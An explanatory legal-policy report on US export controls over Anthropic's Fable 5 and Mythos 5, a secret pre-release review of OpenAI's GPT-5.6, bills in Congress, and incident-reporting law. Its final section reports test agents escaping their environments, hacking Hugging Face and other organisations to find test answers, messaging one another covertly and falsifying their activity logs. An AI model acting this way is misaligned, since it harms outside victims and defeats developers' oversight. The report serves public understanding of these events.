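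The second letter, of 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but it continued to coordinate with the government about which further partners to admit.

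Between the first letter and the last, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier. It says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. The cost is that it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also promised to:

- give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards;
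- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could find the technique. If both sides had already accepted such a scale in June, they could at least have argued about the same question.

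None of the announced changes concerned nationality. Foreigners got Fable 5 back on the same terms as Americans, and Anthropic announced no way to tell them apart. It looks as though the government wanted better safeguards and used export law because that was the tool it had. Lutnick described the talks in similar terms, writing in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

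The government also did not give up the power it had claimed. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the 2 June executive order.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to privately notify one company that it needs a licence for exports that may not have required one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors going to China, usually to restrict dealings with specific counterparties. Kessler said the letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application does. That makes them fast, but fewer officials check them.

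Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is paragraph (b) of BIS's regulation *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. This paragraph lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" of an item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

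A Russian intelligence officer using Fable 5 to look for software flaws would be a fair example of that risk. However, the letter covered every foreign person in every country, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Commerce's best defense of that scope is that the officer would not sign up under his own name. He might use a company in Portugal or a Canadian's login, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality. But he could just as easily borrow an American's login, since the letter left Americans free to use both models.

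Applying for licences was unlikely to help Anthropic either. Under the same regulation, BIS presumes that it will refuse an application, and the applicant must supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. Anthropic would have been applying for a vast number of people who had nothing to do with military intelligence.

The other ground comes from the 2018 Export Control Reform Act. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), Commerce can put interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the next paragraph of the statute requires. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through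 such a process. His answer describes BIS's practice under its regulations, but it does not settle whether the statute requires more when Commerce controls a new technology.

### Does a prompt release the model?

Even if the risk was real, Commerce could require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States, and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The rule calls the second a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange.

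The weights are the easiest case, because giving them to a foreign engineer at Anthropic would probably be a release. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would have affected only Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein notes that it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

In ordinary use, by contrast, Fable 5 stays on its server. When someone in Toronto sends it a prompt, only the answer crosses the border. A Canadian using it in Washington sees the answer but not the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown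 says that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which are still on the bureau's website. Commerce can revise an advisory opinion, but it would be odd to do so through a private letter to one company.

Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because users can train an imitation on a model's answers (distillation). Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. With enough effort, an engineer can work back from object code, which a computer runs, to the source code a programmer wrote. Yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, so the mere possibility of laborious copying does not seem to make access a release.

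That reply works for foreigners inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because the exception for object code appears only in the deemed-export rule. For the user in Toronto, a simpler reply is that an imitation trained on Fable 5's answers is not Fable 5, and Anthropic has not sent Fable 5 anywhere.

Commerce has a better argument about dangerous answers, because answers do leave the server. The regulations define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some outputs, such as those that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. But the letter required a licence for the models, not for particular outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone develop or use. An answer such as a summary of a lease is not technology under this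 definition, so Commerce would have to defend banning every answer as a precaution against a few dangerous ones. That defence would depend on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

Fable 5's public release also gave Anthropic a possible defence. BIS's *Part 734* excludes published information and software from the regulations, and section 734.7 counts software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this a plausible defence. The exception seems a poor fit, since customers cannot pass on a model they never held. But Commerce would have trouble making that objection, because it is hard to see how using a model could give it to a foreigner without also giving it to the public. Mythos 5 could not have qualified for the exception, because only selected partners had access to it.

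Together, the arguments against Commerce look stronger, at least for ordinary customers. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was "plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

Commerce could have created a published control instead. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models above some technical threshold into a temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Other developers would then know whether the control covered their models. It would still be unclear whether a customer who uses a model has received it.

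Congress has been considering a bill on that question, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. According to the official summary on Congress Docket, remote access includes a foreign person's use of an item over the internet from a different location. The main target is Chinese companies that rent American AI chips through the cloud, but using a hosted model also seems to fit the definition if the model is itself a controlled item. The Senate's version is narrower. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that that version's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow even for controlling chips. The bill was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action endorsed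 it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. The Senate sponsors said only that the 2018 act does not "explicitly" address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

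### Three lawyers and one tool

Suppose a partner and two associates at a law firm in Washington, D.C., use a drafting tool that a software company built on Fable 5's API. The partner is a US citizen. One associate was born in China and is a US lawful permanent resident. The other is a Canadian on a work visa.

Under the letter of 12 June, only the Canadian has to lose access. The definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they were born. It also excludes refugees and some others with protected status, as the older wording in the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* spells out. If her use counts as a release, it is a deemed export to Canada. Canada is not on the regulation's list of countries of concern, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

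Anthropic cannot identify her, because it sees only the software company's account and perhaps a code for each user. The software company knows that the law firm is a customer and may have the lawyers' names and email addresses, but these are not reliable evidence of citizenship. Location doesn't help either, because all three are in Washington. A block on foreign internet addresses would not stop the Canadian, but it would stop the partner during a business trip to Toronto.

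The law firm does know its employees' status, because American employers must check each new employee's right to work on a form that separates citizens, permanent residents and people with temporary permission. Anthropic could therefore have complied by having the software company promise to exclude foreign persons and get the same promise from the law firm, which would then have disabled one account. But setting this up for every customer would have taken weeks, and Anthropic would have been relying on the word of people it had never dealt with while facing criminal penalties itself. Because it had only a few hours, a total shutdown was the safe choice.

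Indirect use is harder to classify. If the partner asks the tool for a memo and forwards it to the Canadian, the Canadian has read an answer without using the model. Forwarding the memo is not an export if the export consists of access to the model. If the export consists of the answer, the result depends on whether the memo contains controlled technology, which a memo about a lease does not. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a deemed export may also occur when a company's systems automatically send a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model.

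The letter of 26 June avoided most of these problems for Mythos 5 by approving organisations, including their foreign employees. If the law firm had been on that list, all three lawyers could have used Mythos 5. A provider can carry out this kind of order much more easily because it usually knows which organisations it has contracts with.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, was in much the same position as the software company in this example. It makes drafting and case-management tools for attorneys, built on Anthropic's models, and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., to have the order set aside. According to The Next Web, Legion described the harm in its complaint as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion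 LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the 2018 act.

The case would have been hard to win even with good arguments about the meaning of "export". The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the statute that normally governs judicial review of agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

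The court never decided the question, because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of the firm's lawyers says that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Anthropic was better placed to test the order, but it was not a party to the suit and was negotiating with the department that could lift the order. Another provider in the same position would probably negotiate too, so a court may not decide the question next time either.

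### What lawyers now advise

Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every place where their systems can call a frontier model, including where software picks the model automatically or switches models when one fails. It also advises them to know which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates can reach the model, and to record when they cut off access and what they used instead. A substitute may need its own review, because a client's instructions or a firm's policies may allow one model but not another.

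Contracts usually leave the customer to bear the loss from a suspension. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) cites research at Queen Mary University of London on the main AI vendors' standard terms. Many of these terms let the provider suspend the service when the law requires it. Government orders often count as force majeure, an event outside the parties' control that excuses the provider from performing. The customer usually still has to pay.

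Bristows says that customers with large or strategic deals can negotiate better terms. They can ask the provider to give notice of a suspension, try to overcome it, and restore access promptly. They can also ask for the right to leave without penalty if the model becomes unavailable, or for a lower fee if they have to use a weaker one. On export law, Bristows suggests that the provider should find out whether its product needs a permit and obtain one if so, and that the customer should promise to follow the permit's conditions on users. That division makes sense for the Washington firm, which knows its lawyers' immigration status but cannot know what Commerce has written to Anthropic.

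A small law firm will rarely get such terms, and even good terms cannot restore a model the government has ordered offline. Bristows therefore recommends a continuity plan for any critical use. In June, a tool that could switch to Opus 4.8 would have kept working. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, the tool would have needed a second provider, and Commerce could have sent that provider the same letter if it was American. A firm with a court deadline needs to be able to finish the filing without the tool.

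## GPT-5.6: government review before release

The export order against Anthropic cut off models that customers were already using. Ten days earlier, on 2 June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to let officials examine powerful models before release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through such a review later that month, before the government had finished writing the procedure.

### The executive order

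Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the review of models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department on both. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

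Under that framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was still building counted as covered. It could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who would get the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although people often describe it as ending at public release. The public may have to wait longer, and the order sets no limit on that wait. According to Mondaq, the government had earlier considered a 90-day review.

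The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. According to Tech Policy Press, both a shelved draft from May and the final order ruled this out. Just Security argues that the President had little choice, because a mandatory system would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

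The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. It does not affect their other powers, such as export controls. A developer could not sue to enforce it, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. To challenge a demand for approval, a developer would have to argue that no statute allowed the demand.

### A limited preview at the government's request

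On 26 June, more than a month before the framework was due, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and gave it only to a small group of customers. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that the government had asked it to start with a limited preview. It had also told the government who was taking part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reproduces this statement and a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

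On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. "Green light" is the reporter's phrase; OpenAI used the word "request". The government has not published any document requesting the restriction or ending it.

On 17 July, CNBC reported that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) summarises the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* and writes that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", in effect denying that it approves releases.

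Government records that came to light in the autumn support CNBC's sources on the main point. In a court case over the framework, the government had to list the documents it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the list, which includes 28 messages to AI laboratories that identify trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release. The earliest is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview. The government said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office.

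It seems that companies proposed customers and officials cleared them. The list does not show which laboratories received the messages or whether officials ever rejected a customer. Both accounts from July can be true, because a company may be free to stay out of the process, but once it takes part, officials may have a say over each of its early customers.

That is also a problem for the customers' lawyers. A hospital or bank that wants early access to a new model has to get onto a list it cannot see, and if it fails, it may never learn whether the provider or the government excluded it.

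### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished on time. The withheld records include a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. On 4 August the White House reviewed it with staff from selected technology companies, including Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. An unnamed official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it.

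Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing that collects the press reports.

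The framework excludes open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that these did not yet match the best American models, which is a reason to start with the closed ones. But the exclusion also means that officials review only the releases a provider can still reverse, since published weights can't be recalled. A developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights.

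Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government sent 132 pages in mid-September that disclosed very little. On 30 October, the government withheld in full all 30 records it had found in response to a narrowed request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with the group.

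One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework was that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cited for this protects properly classified information, but an official had called the framework unclassified in August. Perhaps the government classified it later, or classified only parts of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question as of early November.

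The government identified only one record on legal authority, a 24 May draft of the executive order that includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It withheld that record as well.

The demand for publication comes from more than one political camp. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

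A lawyer whose client was not at the August meeting has only the order and the press reports to work from, and they leave four basic questions open:

- Does the framework cover the client's model? The NSA's director decides, using a classified threshold. Someone familiar with the process told Axios in September that the definition amounts to the government telling developers "you know what I mean".
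- How long will the review take? The 30 days are a maximum for one stage. Neither the order nor the reporting explains what happens on day 31 if officials are still worried, or how long a model must stay with trusted partners.
- What are the tests? The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its result without learning how officials reached it.
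- How can the client appeal? The order provides no procedure. Courts normally review an agency's final decisions, and a request that the company has agreed to follow may not count as one.

Smaller companies face an obstacle before review begins. Axios also reported in September that it was still unclear how developers were supposed to approach the government. Some companies that publish weights don't know whether they could submit a model, according to Fortune (2026), and some people worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

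### What the reviewers see and who learns the results

Review before release lets officials test a model themselves while the developer can still change it, instead of relying on the developer's report. Neither the public nor most regulators could do this with Mythos Preview. The order mainly covers cyber capabilities, though, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in another way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

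The reported rules would also require the company to limit its own employees' access to the model during the review. Outsiders usually know little about how developers use unreleased models internally, and Fortune points out that earlier governance proposals had often missed this use. But officials would not learn from a 30-day restriction what employees did with the model before the review or what they will do with it afterward.

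Officials see much less once customers have the model. The order does not give them prompts, account records or reports of misuse. The access logs cover the review period. The lists of trusted partners identify the early users but don't show what they ask for, and there is no such list after a public launch.

The government may get some information back through a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the order also told the Treasury to set up. The government launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE, and AI companies and infrastructure operators can use it to coordinate scanning and repairs. Officials can use it to see which flaws people are finding with AI, but it is a poor way to learn about attackers, who have no reason to report what they find.

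A review also becomes outdated when the provider replaces its classifiers or changes the model's behaviour, or when somebody finds a new jailbreak, any of which can happen within weeks. Anthropic promised in June to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, but that promise covered only Anthropic. In September Axios reported that the framework contained no public standard for reporting incidents. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

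It is unclear how much other governments learn. Axios reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other countries. The framework has evidently not stopped all sharing, since OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute its later model GPT-6 Astra to test.

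The order doesn't require anyone to report to Congress or publish results. Before the order, CAISI was the main public source of official test results in the United States. In June a Republican senator wrote to ask about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports are right, the government began testing models more systematically and disclosing less at about the same time.

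The secrecy limits how a provider can use a successful review. If someone used GPT-5.6 in an attack and the victim sued OpenAI, the company could tell the court that officials examined the model before it went on sale. But the court would have little to weigh, because the standard, the tests and the result may all be classified, and the reviewers examined the model's general abilities, not how OpenAI handled one customer.

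### Is this licensing?

A licence ordinarily permits something that would be illegal without it. No known law made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. People who call the arrangement licensing are therefore claiming something about what happens to a company that declines to take part.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the claim on the day of OpenAI's preview. Its author had argued earlier in June that the order really set up involuntary preapproval, and took the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, later developed the argument. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime. But it notes that the administration pulled one company's models from the market ten days after promising that review would be voluntary, and that two weeks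 later another company accepted a restriction it plainly did not want. After that, the Center argues, every developer has to assume that it may lose a product if it refuses.

Law firms gave clients a milder version of the same warning. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form". According to advice on Mondaq, participation might be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

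The best evidence for the claim is Kessler's reminder to the House in July that BIS has tools it can use if companies do not follow the voluntary process. But no company is publicly known to have refused, so there is no known case of BIS using those tools in response. OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate, including a contract with the Department of Defense. "Licensing in practice" still seems a fair description for the few American companies that make the most capable closed models. It does not fit developers of open models, whom the framework does not cover.

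The review is an unusual form of licensing. A drug company applying to the FDA can read the rules, gets a decision with reasons, and can challenge that decision in court. After the export order, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that the government had arrived at the worst version of licensing, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The framework may have added both since then, but only insiders can tell whether it has.

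Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that clears the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, for early access to a new model before an election. The excluded committee might never find out. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

There is a reasonable case for reviewing models flexibly and confidentially. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency considers dangerous. Publishing the trusted partners' names could draw attackers to them, as Anthropic's partners had feared. Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect it.

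Flexibility matters because the technology changes faster than legislation. Officials can rewrite seven pages in a week. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification of AI systems, made a similar point when he endorsed an early version of one of the bills in Congress. He said in a press release on Capitol Releases that writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". The burden on OpenAI was also small, at least this time, since a 12-day wait is short compared with most regulatory approvals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), however, warned that the new restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

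These are good reasons to keep the tests, the partners' names and the details of unreleased models secret, but much weaker reasons to hide who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can object. Protect Democracy bases this point on the text of the order, in which the President classified only the benchmarking process. The government could publish a short description of the procedure and keep the rest secret.

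### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals to write government review into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

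| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (discussion draft) |
| Approval | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
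| Evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to what happened with GPT-5.6. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would still make a large difference to a lawyer, because the client would know that it needed approval and could cite the statute if the regulator exceeded its powers.

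The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. Since it sets no binding standards, a company might find it harder to predict when the government would intervene.

Only the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they would see a stage that the present framework covers for a few weeks at most. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The main worry is that evaluators inside a company may come to depend on the people they are checking. Independent verifiers have a similar problem if the developer chooses and pays them.

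The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Lawsuits might reveal more about how a model is used after release than any of the testing, because an injured person could ask the court to order the developer to produce its records.

All three would give a power to the Commerce Department by statute, and under the Administrative Procedure Act a company can ordinarily challenge a department's final decision in court unless Congress has excluded review. Congress largely excluded review for export controls in 2018, so whether a bill contains a similar exclusion matters as much as its standards do. A developer would probably find it easier to challenge a formal refusal by Commerce than a bad report from a private verifier, which is not a government agency. Even where review is available, judges tend to defer to the government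 on national security, and a case that takes a year is little use to a company whose model will be out of date in six months. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts whichever power the government uses to restrict a model, which would prevent the government from avoiding review by using export law.

None of the three bills is about to take effect. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one sponsor is a Republican. If enacted, it would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

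The White House is also adding its own requirements. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump set up a "super intelligence" task force in October, and that it has to reconcile sharply divided Cabinet factions. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

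## Agents that left their test environments: incident reports and the EU's powers to inspect

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, without a person approving each step. The export order on Fable 5 and the review of GPT-5.6 both concerned people outside the company who wanted to use a model. These incidents began in the companies' own tests and not with a customer's request, so checks on customers could not have prevented them.

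### What OpenAI knew and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated attacker had got into its systems. The attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED. On 21 July, OpenAI said the attacker was a group of its own agents.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well several models could attack software. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to see what the models could do without them. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

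OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. Its fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had brought down an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the service and restarted the tests. The people leading that response did not realise that agents had been leaving messages for one another, which should not have been possible.

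The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Another alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to stop the tests and investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first noticed something wrong. By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken some private data. They had also used other people's accounts on four other services.

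The alert of 27 June came one day after OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. As far as is publicly known, officials would not have learned from the government's review about agents misbehaving on OpenAI's own machines.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. The company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the firm that had provided the test environments. It published its findings on 30 July.

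Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. These break-ins might never have become known if OpenAI had kept quiet or Anthropic had not gone back through its records.

The causes were different from those at OpenAI. Anthropic's agents did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet. The models had been told there was no connection, and for most of each run they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. That is only a partial excuse, because Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking one company even after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target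 was real, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic and then the Commerce Department had strictly limited who could use Mythos 5, but those limits did not apply to Anthropic's own use. Anthropic ran its tests without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse. It says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened.

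After the incident, OpenAI measured how much such safeguards reduced a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate of attempts could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. A regulator testing the public product in June would have seen much better behaviour than OpenAI's staff could have seen in their own laboratory. A provider's limits on customers are therefore no evidence that its own use of its models is safe.

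Meta has also disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local adds that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Did American law require a report?

Three laws are relevant, but only two of them applied in the summer of 2026.

| | In force in July 2026? | Event that triggers a report | Deadline |
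|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay |

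SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, probably did not cover the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April. Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the act against the OpenAI incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe. Those three did not apply because nobody was physically hurt and the damage was limited.

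The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet each condition but found it far from clear that it met them all. The agents had escaped OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have just used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply. The condition on catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet. On 10 August a state official told a California Assembly hearing that the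 hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

Better evidence of deception emerged sixteen days later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which would directly mislead a developer monitoring them.

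The argument on catastrophic risk is also stronger than it first looked. The act defines such risk to include large-scale harm from a model that evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's agents did both, on a small scale. Whether that materially raises the risk of a billion-dollar attack is a matter of judgement, but OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. So SB 53 arguably required a report, though California does not seem to agree. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

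The case for covering Anthropic's incidents is weaker. Its agents attacked outsiders, but there is no sign that they tried to deceive Anthropic.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer can't tell whether it must report an incident until it knows whether its model was deceptive and how dangerous the deception was. A report should help establish those facts. They would prefer a rule that requires reports of any unexpected event that reveals advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or exposes a security failure. Such a rule would cover the incidents at both companies. It would also produce many more reports, but Arnold and Llerena point out that current law requires little more than a date and a brief summary in each.

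### The summaries of internal use

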